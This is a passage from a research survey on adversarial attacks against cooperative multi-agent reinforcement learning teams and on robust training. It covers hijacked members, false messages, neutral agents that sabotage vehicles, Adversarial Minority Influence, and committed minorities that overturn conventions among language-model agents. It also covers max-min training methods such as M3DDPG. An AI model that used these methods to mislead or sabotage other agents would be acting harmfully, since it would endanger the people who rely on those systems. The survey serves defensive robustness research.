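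Altering the Stalker's observations reduced the team's reward by 10.62, while directly controlling its actions with the version of the adversarial policy that avoids hard-to-induce actions reduced it by 10.65. Control over actions is stronger in principle, but here an adversary could get nearly the same result by tampering with a sensor. An untargeted attack on the observations was much less effective and left the team winning 28.7% of games, more than when the Stalker acted at random. Making an agent choose wrong actions is therefore not enough for an effective attack, because some mistakes do the team little harm.

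### False messages

Agents that learn to exchange messages can share what each sees. In one StarCraft task, only one unit can find the enemies, and it has to tell its teammates where they are. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when one agent in such a team sends false messages.

One kind of adversary takes over the outgoing messages of a randomly chosen agent but doesn't change its actions. It uses reinforcement learning to learn how to alter the messages so that the team's reward falls, with a penalty for making them too different from the originals. The loyal agents don't know which agent is malicious.

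In a hunting task, three predators chase six prey, and a catch needs at least two predators at once. The attack lowered the team's return by 40%, or by 33% when failed catches carried a penalty. Early in the adversary's training, when its edits to the messages were close to random noise, the return hardly changed. The harm therefore came from the content of the false messages and not just from the loss of accurate ones.

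In a traffic task, cars have to cross junctions without colliding. The team's success rate dropped from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy map and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a harder one. The second drop is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the attacked team runs from about 81% to 96%. Win rates also fell sharply in two StarCraft tasks where the units need to communicate.

As a defence, Xue and colleagues added a filter with two parts. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a second network tries to restore suspicious messages to what the sender would normally have sent. They trained the filter in simulation, where they knew which messages were false and what the originals had been. The filter brought the success rates in the traffic task back to 96.4% and 93.2%, and the StarCraft win rates to around 60% and 55%. It worked poorly when they disabled either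 part.

They then froze the filter and trained the adversary against it. In the hunting task, the return fell again, by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. They therefore trained a growing collection of attacks and filters. In each round, an algorithm calculates an equilibrium between the two collections, which gives each side a random mixture of its policies. It then adds a new attack trained against the mixture of filters and a new filter trained against the mixture of attacks. This improved the team's expected return over a single filter in all six main tests, by roughly 2–11%. These gains are modest, and the team may still be vulnerable to attacks that the training never produced.

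Xue and colleagues excluded attacks in which agents influence one another only through their behaviour, reasoning that the attacker would act bizarrely and be easy to detect. Gleave and colleagues' blocker also acted bizarrely, but it still won, because the runner's policy could not make use of that fact.

### Agents that belong to neither side

Hijacking a team member or its messages requires some access to the team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that needs no such access. The adversaries are neutral agents that share the victims' environment but have no part in their task. One possible attacker the paper describes is a company that wants to make a rival's self-driving cars crash.

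Such an attacker wouldn't know the victims' rewards, so it couldn't train on −R. Peng and colleagues instead reward the neutral agents for causing damage to the victims and delays to their task, two common causes of failure. The neutral agents also see only part of the environment, which makes it hard to judge their progress during an episode. Peng and colleagues therefore train a recurrent neural network to estimate a reward for each time step from the agents' observations, so that the estimates add up to a score based on the final outcome.

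On SMAC, the attack reduced the win rate of a team of eight marines from 95% to 8%, and that of a mixed team of ten units from 96% to 0%. In a driving simulator, three adversarial cars on a highway cut the success rate of three victims from 100% to 12%. At an intersection, three adversarial cars cut a single victim's success rate from 72% to 28%. Peng and colleagues claim that the attack cuts win rates to 10% or less in every scenario, but the success rates in both driving scenarios stayed above that.

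These victims were whole teams or vehicles with all their own members intact, so the loss of an ally can't explain the results. Peng and colleagues object that it could explain Li and colleagues' results on hijacked members, since one member acting randomly can already make a team fail much more often. Peng and colleagues' own results are ambiguous because neutral cars can physically get in the way, so a low success rate doesn't show whether the cars confused the victims or blocked them. A masking test like Gleave and colleagues' could distinguish the two.

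Retraining the victims gave mixed results. On one StarCraft map, it raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. In a duel between single marines, an existing defence called PATROL kept the victim's win rate under attack at 82%, but that rate dropped to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them.

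### Hard cases

A broken robot has no aims, but it can do nearly as much harm as an adversary, as the randomly acting Stalker did. *BARD-MARL* (2026), which is about communicating traffic signals, counts both faults and attacks as Byzantine behaviour, meaning that a member may act arbitrarily and the others don't know which member it is. Its test cases include signals that repeat one action, signals with noisy observations, and groups that coordinate their phases to cause harm.

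If a team can handle the worst possible behaviour from a member, it can also handle a fault in that member. But preparing for the worst can lower the team's average reward. Suppose that in the example with two plans, the third agent is loyal but unreliable and takes part 80% of the time. The joint plan then earns 8 on average, while a team that assumes the third agent is hostile chooses the pair plan and earns 6.

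A new partner with different habits is harder to classify. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents can adapt so closely to those they trained with that seemingly strong policies fail against unfamiliar opponents. The same dependence could make a team fail with a well-meaning newcomer. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), robots first trained alongside a simulated human who moved at random. A second simulated human, trained to make a robot fail, learned that loitering near a corner made the robot freeze. A real person might wait at that corner for an ordinary reason, and the robot would presumably still freeze.

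The two people may behave the same way in a single episode, but the difference appears when the robot adapts. If the robot learns to go around someone standing at the corner, the ordinary person no longer blocks it, whereas an adversary that keeps learning will look for another way to stop it.

An adversary may also want something other than the team's failure. Zhu and colleagues studied teams that learn to earn a high reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Their adversary alters the observations of a few agents to make this cost as high as possible, while keeping the team's reward within a small margin η of normal:

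maximise safety cost, subject to reward under attack ≥ normal reward − η.

The attack first chooses harmful actions for all the affected agents together, assuming that the remaining agents will try to limit the danger. It then looks for small changes to the observations that cause those actions. Zhu and colleagues report that safety costs were higher than with earlier attacks, while task rewards stayed near normal. They also proved an upper limit on the added cost, which quadruples when the number of affected agents doubles but only doubles when the permitted change to each observation doubles. This suggests that affecting more agents matters more than making larger changes, although a real attack may add much less cost than the limit allows.

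This attacker hardly qualifies as an adversary if the term means something that lowers the team's reward. That definition works only if the reward includes everything the team's owners care about. Where safety is a separate cost, a team under this attack would score as almost perfectly robust on a test that measures only how much reward it keeps.

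## How one agent can mislead the majority

Lin and colleagues' Stalker hurt its team mostly by staying away from the fight. A hijacked agent can do more harm if it also makes loyal agents act badly. In the example with two plans, suppose the loyal agents can see the third agent and choose the joint plan only if it heads for the meeting place. If it openly stays away, they switch to the pair plan and earn 6 instead of 10. If it heads for the meeting place and then stops short, they choose the joint plan and earn 0. The team loses 4 without the third agent's help and another 6 because of the false signal.

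One agent can mislead a team because members learn to treat one another's behaviour as information. An agent in a Dec-POMDP sees only part of the state, and its teammates' movements can reveal some of the rest. For example, a marine that retreats may have seen enemies the others can't. During training all members work for the same reward, so these cues are usually reliable, and agents that act on them earn more reward. They get no practice in ignoring cues from a teammate that acts to make them fail.

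Li and colleagues designed an attack called Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), in which the adversary controls one member of a cooperative team. As in Gleave and colleagues' two-player games, the adversary influences the others only through that member's actions. It can't choose which member it controls, and it doesn't know the victims' network weights or rewards. It can use the full state while it trains in a simulator, but after training it has only its own observations.

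Attacking a team raises two problems that don't arise with a single victim. All the agents influence one another, so it is hard to tell which changes in a victim's behaviour the adversary caused. And a mistake by one victim may not matter much if its teammates can make up for it, so the adversary needs to find mistakes that are harmful in combination.

### Measuring influence

AMI trains a network to predict each victim's next action from the current state and all the agents' current actions. One could use these predictions to measure the adversary's influence as mutual information, which is how much knowing the adversary's action reduces uncertainty about the victim's next action. MARL researchers often use this measure to study how cooperating agents affect one another.

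Let s be the state, a the adversary's action, b the victims' current actions and v one victim's next action. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H. For a choice between two actions, H is 0 bits if the choice is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely. The mutual information is

I(a; v | s, b) = −H(v | s, a, b) + H(v | s, b).

Li and colleagues call −H(v | s, a, b) the majority term, which is highest when the adversary's action leaves no doubt about what the victim will do next. They call H(v | s, b) the minority term, which is highest when the victim's next action is hardest to predict without knowing the adversary's action.

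For example, suppose a victim can step left or right, and the adversary advances or retreats with equal probability.

| Victim's behaviour | Majority term | Minority term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps left 90% of the time if the adversary advances, and right 90% of the time if it retreats | −0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Steps left or right at random, whatever the adversary does | −1 | 1 | 0 |

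The majority term is highest in the first row, where the victim carries on with its routine. The victims' policies are fixed and the adversary's is not, so Li and colleagues argue that the adversary can raise this term most easily by fitting in with what the victims already do. The term also penalises the adversary for confusing a victim. The attacker may want a victim to move at random, but the mutual information is then 0, the same as for an undisturbed victim. AMI therefore drops the majority term.

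The minority term alone isn't a good measure of harm either. In the last row it is at its maximum even though the adversary's action has no effect on the victim. Random behaviour may also harm the team less than a well-chosen mistake.

### Choosing a target for each victim

Maximising the minority term amounts to pushing the victim's predicted behaviour towards a uniform distribution, in which all actions are equally likely. AMI replaces that distribution with a specific target action for each victim. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as SMAC, the adversary's reward at each time step works out as

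r − 2λ × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₖ)].

Here r is the adversary's reward for harming the team, k is the number of victims, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that victim i takes its target action. The penalty is zero when every pᵢ is 1, and λ sets its weight relative to r. To exclude the majority term, AMI averages each prediction over all the actions the adversary's policy might have taken, instead of using only the action it took.

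A second learner, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses the targets. It observes the full state and learns by trial and error which combinations of victim actions lead to the highest r. It takes no actions in the environment and affects the adversary only through the penalty. Because the two learn together, the oracle can target serious mistakes when the adversary strongly influences the victims and smaller ones when it has little influence. The adversary needs the oracle only during training.

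Targets have to be joint because a team's mistakes interact. The team loses little if one marine out of nine shoots at a different enemy from the rest, but if all nine shoot at different enemies, they may kill none of them in time.

### Tests on simulated teams and real robots

Li and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO, a policy gradient method with a centralised critic, and then froze their policies. In each team, the adversary took over the first agent. Six of the tasks were SMAC battles, and six came from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents control different joints of one simulated robot and try to move it quickly in a given direction. Li and colleagues compared AMI with four other attacks. Three of these, including Gleave and colleagues' adversarial policy, were designed for two-player games, and the fourth was designed for teams. AMI was the strongest attack in 10 of the 12 tasks.

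Every attack took the same member from the team, so the loss of that member's help can't explain AMI's advantage over the other attacks. But AMI may also have been better at direct sabotage. In the MuJoCo tasks, a hijacked joint can slow the whole robot mechanically, even if the other agents respond sensibly. The comparison doesn't include a hijacked agent that stood still or acted at random, so it doesn't rule out Peng and colleagues' objection that losing an ally could explain the damage.

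The robot experiment gives clearer evidence that a victim was misled. Ten small e-puck2 robots, one of them the adversary, started at scattered positions in an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. Li and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and ran them unchanged on the robots. The adversary's reward was the distance between the robots, so it could earn some reward just by driving away. Under the rival attacks, it only drove away, and the other robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one loyal robot gathered with the adversary instead of with the others. In ten real trials of each attack, AMI scored an average of 5.43 more than the best rival and significantly more than every rival in statistical tests. However, the adversary drew away only one of nine loyal robots, so it didn't mislead the majority in this task.

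More victims made mistakes in a SMAC battle of ten marines against eleven. The victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the early group faced the whole enemy army alone and died. The victims also spread their fire instead of killing one enemy at a time, which left more enemies alive to shoot back.

The oracle's targets help explain both mistakes. At the start, it encouraged two marines to move north, and they arrived later than those that went straight east. During the fight, it encouraged three marines to shoot at different enemies. It also adapted to how easily the adversary could influence each marine, settling on fairly definite targets for two that were easy to influence and varying the target more for one that was harder to influence. Li and colleagues interpret this variation as an attempt just to keep that marine from taking its best action.

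This suggests the adversary steered the marines as well as depriving them of a fighter. However, the detailed analysis covers only one map, and a losing team might scatter its fire for other reasons.

Li and colleagues then tested variants of AMI on two tasks. One was a StarCraft battle between eight units and nine, and the other was HalfCheetah, a running robot whose six joints each have their own agent. The attack weakened when they restored the majority term, and also when they dropped the targets and made the victims' actions as uncertain as possible. On HalfCheetah, the version with the majority term did worse than the plain adversarial policy, which has no influence measure. Adding ordinary mutual information to the plain policy's reward also often weakened its attack, and the harm grew with the weight on that measure. These results support the argument that the majority term encourages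 conformity, but only indirectly, because they measure how well the attack worked and not how closely the adversary conformed.

AMI also requires tuning λ. The best value was 0.1 in the StarCraft battle and 1 on HalfCheetah, and higher values weakened the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that a high λ makes learning unstable and magnifies errors in predicting the victims' actions.

### The psychology behind the name

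In social psychology, minority influence is when a small group wins a larger one over to its view. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux ran the classic experiment in 1969. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how groups of four genuine participants and two actors named the colour of slides that were all blue but varied in brightness. All six people had first passed a colour vision test.

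| What the actors said | Share of participants' answers that were "green" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (six participants answered privately, with no actors) | 0.25% |
| "Green" for two-thirds of the slides and "blue" for the rest | 1.25% |
| "Green" for every slide | 8.42% |

A consistent minority therefore changed about one answer in twelve, while an inconsistent one had almost no effect. In a 1976 experiment with the same method, participants answered "green" 10.07% of the time when two consistent actors faced four participants, and 40.16% of the time when four consistent actors faced two. A minority could influence a majority, but a majority had far more influence on what people said aloud.

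Moscovici thought that minorities mainly change what people think in private. After the 1969 experiment, participants took a separate test with coloured disks. Those who had heard the consistent minority used "green" for some disks that people usually see as closer to blue. The effect was stronger among participants who had not changed their answers in the group. But Moscovici and Personnaz admitted in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task* (1980) that participants might simply have picked up the habit of saying "green".

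To rule this out, they asked about afterimages, the colours people see on a white screen after a slide disappears. The afterimage is yellow-orange for a blue slide and red-purple for a green one. An actor called a blue slide green, and participants learned that either 18% or 82% of earlier participants had agreed with her. Their reported afterimages shifted towards red-purple only when they believed she was in the minority, and the shift was clearer after she had left the room.

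Later studies cast doubt on this result. According to Butera and colleagues, one replication found the same shift when the actor represented a majority, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. A further study reported that the original slide let through a lot of green light. With a purer blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way. The strange answers may therefore have made participants look harder at the slide without changing what they believed about it.

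The analogy with AMI is loose. Moscovici's actors influenced people by consistently repeating one view, whereas the AMI adversary can push different victims towards different actions without taking any of those actions itself. In both cases, a few members change the behaviour of others without having the numbers to outvote them.

### Persuasion or misreading

Moscovici also claimed that a minority's influence lasts after the minority has gone. The victims in AMI can't change in this way because their network weights stay fixed, so the same history of observations and actions always gives the same probabilities for a victim's next action. The adversary works by leading victims into situations where their existing policies produce bad actions.

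A victim's policy may work as it did in training but lead to a bad choice because a cue it relies on is now false. In the gathering task, for instance, a robot may have learned that another robot nearby marks a good place to stop. The adversary may also behave so unlike any normal teammate that the victim's network outputs poor actions, as seems to have happened to Gleave and colleagues' runner.

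These two explanations suggest different defences. If the problem is unfamiliar behaviour, a detector might flag it, or the team could train with a wider range of partners. But a false cue can look normal, and members that learn to ignore that kind of cue lose useful information when their teammates are loyal.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by having a loyal robot make the same movements in ordinary conditions to see whether its teammates follow, or by measuring how much the victims' observations during an attack differ from those in training. Li and colleagues report neither test. The robot that joined the adversary seems to have followed a false cue, while the marines' scattered fire could have either cause.

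### How harm grows with the size of the minority

AMI's tests used only one adversary at a time. A second hijacked member would probably increase the damage, because the team would lose more help and the two adversaries could coordinate their false cues. The tests don't show how much the damage would increase, and neither does Zhu and colleagues' result on the number of affected agents, because it is only an upper limit.

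Research on people suggests two ways that influence might grow with group size. In some models that Butera and colleagues describe, each extra member of a group adds influence, but less than the one before. A later analysis found that, for most studies, these models fit the data no better than a straight line. In other models, a minority has limited effect until it reaches a critical size, and then it converts everyone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites models that put this critical size between 10% and 40% of the population, and an experiment with people that put it at about 25%.

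They looked for tipping points in populations of language-model agents. Each agent was a copy of a general-purpose language model, from 2024 or earlier, that received the rules of a game in a written prompt. The agents were not trained as a MARL team. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's most recent interactions, usually the last five, and didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population.

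Populations that started with no history settled on one letter without central direction. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable such a convention was by starting with a population whose members remembered only one letter, then adding committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention. The stronger convention is the letter that populations of that model more often settled on by themselves.

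| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger convention | To overturn the weaker convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. One committed agent in 48 could overturn the weaker convention among Llama 3 agents, and Llama 3.1 agents abandoned theirs without any committed agents. Among Llama 2 agents, overturning the stronger convention took a two-thirds majority. The exact numbers are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

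The difference between strong and weak conventions would have been hard to predict by testing agents alone. On their first choice, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference between the two letters. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3 agents and all 40 of Llama 3.1 agents settled on the same letter. The preference developed as agents responded to their past matches and mismatches.

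Overturning a convention doesn't necessarily lower a team's final reward, because once everyone has switched, the agents match again and earn 100 points each. The loss can therefore be greatest just below the tipping point. If four of 24 agents are committed to the new letter and the other 20 keep the old one, about 29% of random pairs fail to match, and the average payoff falls from 100 to about 57. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, adding a fifth committed agent was enough to convert everyone, which would bring the payoff back to 100. An adversary that wanted low scores would do better to keep the agents from agreeing. The game has no joint task that depends on each member's work, so it doesn't show how much a faulty member would lower a team's results.

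Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether these agents developed conventions of their own. They showed the game's rules to 14 language models. Most recognised a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing research findings from their training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that committed minorities could not have succeeded if the agents were following a script. The standard advice in such a game is to keep an established convention, but these agents abandoned theirs. The models they questioned also identified the game as one against a single partner, not in a population.

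This is a good argument that the agents had not memorised the outcome for the whole population, but they may still have learned a simple rule from their training data. In one set of tests, agents with a single past interaction repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. A committed minority can exploit such a rule wherever it came from, because each meeting with a committed agent adds a failure to the other agent's memory.

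The language models' weights were also fixed, yet a minority could change their behaviour, and the change would probably last. After a switch, the agents' memories contain only the new letter, and in three of the four models, populations that started with a shared letter in memory kept using it. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent lasting influence if an agent's memory carries over between interactions. A MARL policy that takes its history as input usually starts each episode with an empty history. An adversary could mislead such a team for the rest of an episode, but would have to start again in the next.

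## Training for the worst case

Cooperative learners normally get no practice with a hostile partner. Adversarial training provides it by adding disturbances chosen or learned to hurt the team. Most methods aim for a max-min policy, the policy whose worst possible result is best:

max over π of min over ν in A of V(π, ν).

Here π is the team's joint policy, ν is the adversary's policy, A is the set of adversaries the designers want to prepare for, and V is the team's expected return. If the threat is a hijacked third agent, A might contain every policy that agent could follow.

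### The argument for the max-min policy

Let g(π) be the inner minimum, which is the return the policy π is guaranteed against every adversary in A. The case for maximising it has four premises:

1. A team that earns g(π) against the worst adversary in A earns at least as much against every other adversary in A. This is true by the definition of a minimum.
2. The adversary the team actually meets is in A. A team prepared for one hijacked member has no guarantee against two, or against altered observations.
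3. Training finds the true minimum, or at least something close to it.
4. A higher guarantee is worth the return the team gives up when the adversary is milder or absent.

Whether a best policy exists also depends on how the objective is defined. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies teams in which an adversary can alter every member's observations. It shows that sometimes no policy has the best worst case from every starting state, because a choice that helps in one state hurts in another. However, if the objective weights starting states by their probabilities, and there are finitely many states and actions, a max-min policy always exists.

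### When the minimum is only approximate

In practice, the adversary ν̂ that training finds may not be the worst one. Since ν̂ can't do more harm than the worst adversary, V(π, ν̂) is at least g(π), and any error makes the team look safer than it is.

A small error in ν̂ does little damage. If ν̂ is within ε of the true minimum for every policy, the policy with the highest ν̂ has a true guarantee within ε of the best possible. But ε is usually unknown for a neural network, and the error may be large for the policies that training prefers, because the outer maximisation favours policies whose weaknesses the training adversary has missed.

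One policy from the two-plan example has the loyal agents choose the joint plan only if they see the third agent heading for the meeting place. If the training adversary has learned only to stay away openly, this policy seems to guarantee 6 and earns 10 with a loyal partner, so it looks better than always choosing the pair plan. But its true guarantee is 0, because an adversary can head for the meeting place and stop short.

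### Origins in single-agent learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies learned in simulation to keep working when the real world differed from the simulator, for example when a floor was more slippery. They treated such differences as extra forces on the robot and trained a second agent, the adversary, to choose the forces. The robot received the ordinary reward r, and the adversary received −r. They updated the robot's policy for a while with the adversary's policy frozen, then did the reverse, and repeated the cycle. Treating nature as an opponent is an idea from control theory, and an earlier version of robust reinforcement learning dates from 2005.

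The adversary kept learning because a robot could overfit to the pushes of a fixed adversary. The adversary's maximum force was adjustable, and setting it to zero made the method the same as ordinary training. Very strong forces made learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary could always stop the robot from doing its task, leaving the robot with nothing to learn from.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. The policies trained with an adversary generally kept more reward when a newly trained adversary pushed the robot or when the robot's mass or the friction changed. They lost almost no reward in undisturbed conditions, where the best policy scored 7% and 8% higher than with ordinary training on two tasks, about 1% lower on two others, and the same on the fifth.

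### MADDPG and its policy ensembles

MADDPG trains agent i's critic Qᵢ, which sees all the agents' actions, by moving its estimate towards

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′),

where x′ is the next state information, such as all the agents' observations, and each a′ is the action that agent's policy would choose there. It then adjusts agent i's policy in the direction that raises Qᵢ. If the other agents' policies are unknown, agent i can learn approximations of them from their behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found that this worked as well as using the true policies in a task where a speaker tells a listener which landmark to visit.

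In the same task, the listener reached the right landmark 84% of the time with MADDPG, compared with 32% for the best algorithm without a shared critic. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the other algorithms gave the speaker inconsistent feedback, since a correct message earned a penalty whenever the listener went the wrong way. A critic that receives both agents' actions as input can distinguish a wrong message from a wrong move.

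A critic of this kind doesn't stop agents from overfitting to the opponents they train with. Lowe and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of two or three policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. This table compares single-policy teams with ensemble teams, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Task and measure | Adversary's policy | Team with a single policy | Team with an ensemble |
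|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: time steps the adversary holds the target (lower is better for the team) | Single | 7.94 | 7.74 |
| | Ensemble | 8.35 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: time steps the adversary spends at the target (lower is better) | Single | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| | Ensemble | 5.55 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey: collisions with the prey (higher is better) | Single | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| | Ensemble | 0.125 | 0.17 |

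The ensemble helped the team in all six comparisons. The gains were only 3–5% against single-policy adversaries, and since the averages have no margins of error, some of these gains could be due to chance. The larger gains, 20% and 36%, came in physical deception and predator-prey against adversaries that were also ensembles.

Ensemble training maximises a team's average return over a few opponents, each pursuing its own reward, rather than the team's worst-case return. A hostile policy unlike any of those opponents can therefore still defeat the team.

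### M3DDPG: the worst action at every step

A different Li from the one behind Adversarial Minority Influence led the work on a max-min version of MADDPG. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, called it M3DDPG. It changes the critic's target to

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ × min over the other agents' actions of Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′),

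with agent i's own action still chosen by its policy. The critic thus learns the return agent i would get if all the others acted against it at every later step. The policy update uses the same minimum.

Taken literally, this objective is too pessimistic for a team. In the example with two plans, each loyal agent would assume that the other loyal agent is hostile too. Because the pair plan needs both of them, it would expect 0 from either plan and have no reason to prefer the pair plan. Taking the minimum also lets the others choose their actions already knowing agent i's, although in the game everyone acts at once.

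M3DDPG doesn't compute this minimum exactly. The actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network, so an exact search is intractable, and even a long approximate search at every update would be too slow. Instead, the algorithm starts from the actions the other agents would normally take and moves each one a single small step in the direction that lowers Qᵢ fastest:

aⱼ* = aⱼ − α × (gradient of Qᵢ with respect to aⱼ).

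With α = 0, the method is MADDPG. A larger α prepares the agent for greater changes but makes learning harder. Li, Wu and colleagues found that a fixed α could make training very unstable because the gradient's size varies. They therefore fixed the step length, and in harder environments made it proportional to the size of the action. They chose α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

The shortcut can miss the worst case, as a made-up critic shows. Suppose an opponent's action a is a number between −1 and 1, and agent i's value is 5 − a² when a is positive and 5 − 5a² when it is negative. The opponent currently chooses 0.2, which gives a value of 4.96. A downhill step one-tenth the size of the action moves it to 0.22, where the value is about 4.95. Further downhill steps would end at a = 1, where the value is 4. The true minimum is 0, at a = −1, but to reach it the action must first pass through a =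 0, where the value rises to 5.

Li, Wu and colleagues compared M3DDPG with MADDPG on covert communication, keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. They had teams trained with each method play against adversaries trained with each method, from 2,500 fixed starting positions. In all four tasks, the team scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and the adversary was trained with MADDPG, and lowest when the methods were swapped.

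In a second test, which came closer to a worst case, the researchers froze the teams and trained a new adversary against each one, rewarding it with the negative of the team's reward. Teams trained with M3DDPG kept more reward than teams trained with standard MADDPG in all four tasks. This is better evidence of robustness, because each new adversary could adapt to the team it faced. But these adversaries were opponents or outsiders rather than hijacked team members, and the test doesn't show whether M3DDPG is better than an ensemble.

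Li, Wu and colleagues note that, in principle, only the competitors' actions should need changing. But they found that smaller changes to teammates' actions also improved the policies, which suggests that some practice with unreliable teammates can help even when no teammate is hostile. They also acknowledge that a single gradient step explores only nearby actions, so a team may still fail against opponents with drastically different strategies. Later tests of M3DDPG that are relevant to this limit are discussed under how robustness is measured.

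Robustness to other agents' actions may also carry over poorly to other kinds of attack. Han and colleagues trained an adversary to alter the agents' observations in cooperative navigation. Under this attack, the average reward was −538 for MADDPG and −516 for M3DDPG, a small difference given how much rewards varied. Their method, RMA3C, which trains an adversary for each agent's observations, scored −401. It may have done better partly because it had trained alongside the adversary used in the attack.

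### What caution costs

If the loyal agents in the example can't observe the third agent before they decide, the max-min choice is the pair plan, which guarantees 6. With this plan, the team earns 6 instead of 10 when the third agent is loyal.

Now suppose the third agent is hostile with probability p and loyal otherwise. The joint plan earns 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 when p is below 0.4.

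| Chance that the third agent is hostile | Joint plan, average reward | Pair plan, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |

If only one partner in ten is hostile, the team's average reward under max-min is a third lower than it could have been. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, object to max-min because a policy optimised for adversarial conditions is usually suboptimal when everyone cooperates.

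If a result of 0 means a crash, the team's owners may accept a lower average reward to avoid it. The probability p may also be unknown, and an attacker can change it by targeting teams that rely on the joint plan. But these arguments for worst-case training are weak when failures are random, minor and rare.

The loss in performance from worst-case training also depends on the task. Pinto and colleagues' robots lost almost none because a gait that withstands a push can also be a good gait without one. In the example, the team can't follow both plans, so if it can't tell in advance whether its partner is hostile, it has to accept a worse result in one case or the other.

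Designers can also make the training adversary less severe by limiting its strength, as Pinto and colleagues did, or by including it in only some episodes. If it appears in a fraction p of episodes, a team in the example would learn the joint plan when p is below 0.4 and the pair plan when p is above 0.4. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes MARTA, a method that controls the timing of failures within an episode. One learner, the switcher, decides which member fails and when, and an adversary then makes that member act either at random or as harmfully as possible. The switcher causes failures only in states where they affect performance most, so the team doesn't have to learn as though a member could fail at any moment.

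### Adversaries that want something else

Kazari and Dán also object that faulty members and many real adversaries don't try to minimise the team's reward. If such behaviour is in A, the max-min policy still earns at least its guarantee, but a different policy might earn far more.

Kazari and Dán measure this loss as regret, the difference between the best return the team could get against the adversary it faces and the return it does get. For a single max-min policy, they prove only that regret is at most V_max − V_min, where V_max is the return of a fully cooperative team and V_min is the lowest return one hijacked member can impose on that team's ordinary policies. In the example, this bound is 10. The pair plan's actual regret is just under 4 against a hijacked third agent that nearly always takes part in the joint plan, so the bound is loose, but the loss is still considerable. Their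 own method, BATPAL, prepares for adversaries of several levels of severity and belongs with the methods for teams that don't know who the adversary is.

### Local solutions and overfitting

Training a team for the max-min policy may not find it. The return isn't a simple function of a neural network's weights, so gradient methods can settle at a point where no small change helps either side. The same problem appears in the theory of adversarial team games, where the method of Kalogiannis and colleagues is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but not the team's best one.

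Taking turns can also fail. In the pennies game, suppose each side fully adapts to the other before the next turn. If the adversary plays tails, both team members learn to play tails. The adversary then switches to heads, the team follows, and the cycle continues. The team never learns to toss fair coins, which would guarantee it an average payoff of 1/4. Wherever training stops, the adversary's next reply can reduce the team's payoff to 0. Smaller updates may reduce this cycling, but they don't guarantee a good solution.

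Searching more carefully for the inner minimum solves only part of the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies a single agent whose true reward is uncertain. For problems small enough to store the policy as a table, a formula gives the exact worst reward for any policy. But the proof guarantees only that the agent's policy reaches an approximate stationary point, where small changes bring little improvement, so a better policy may exist elsewhere.

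Kazari and Dán also warn that a team can overfit to slight variations of one adversary and then fail to recognise another kind of hostile behaviour. The team may earn less than the max-min policy was supposed to guarantee. In that case training has overestimated the guarantee, so the shortfall doesn't contradict the first premise. Gleave and colleagues' runner, for example, learned to withstand one adversary and then lost to a new one.

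The usual way to train for the worst case is to keep changing the adversary during training. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested this on cooperative agents that face free-riders, scoring each team by how much a newly trained free-rider could exploit it. Teams that had trained against a static adversary scored 1.8–2.2, while teams whose adversary also learned scored about 1.2–1.5 (lower is better). These results support training against adversaries that learn, at least when the adversaries are free-riders, but they come from only five training runs per method.

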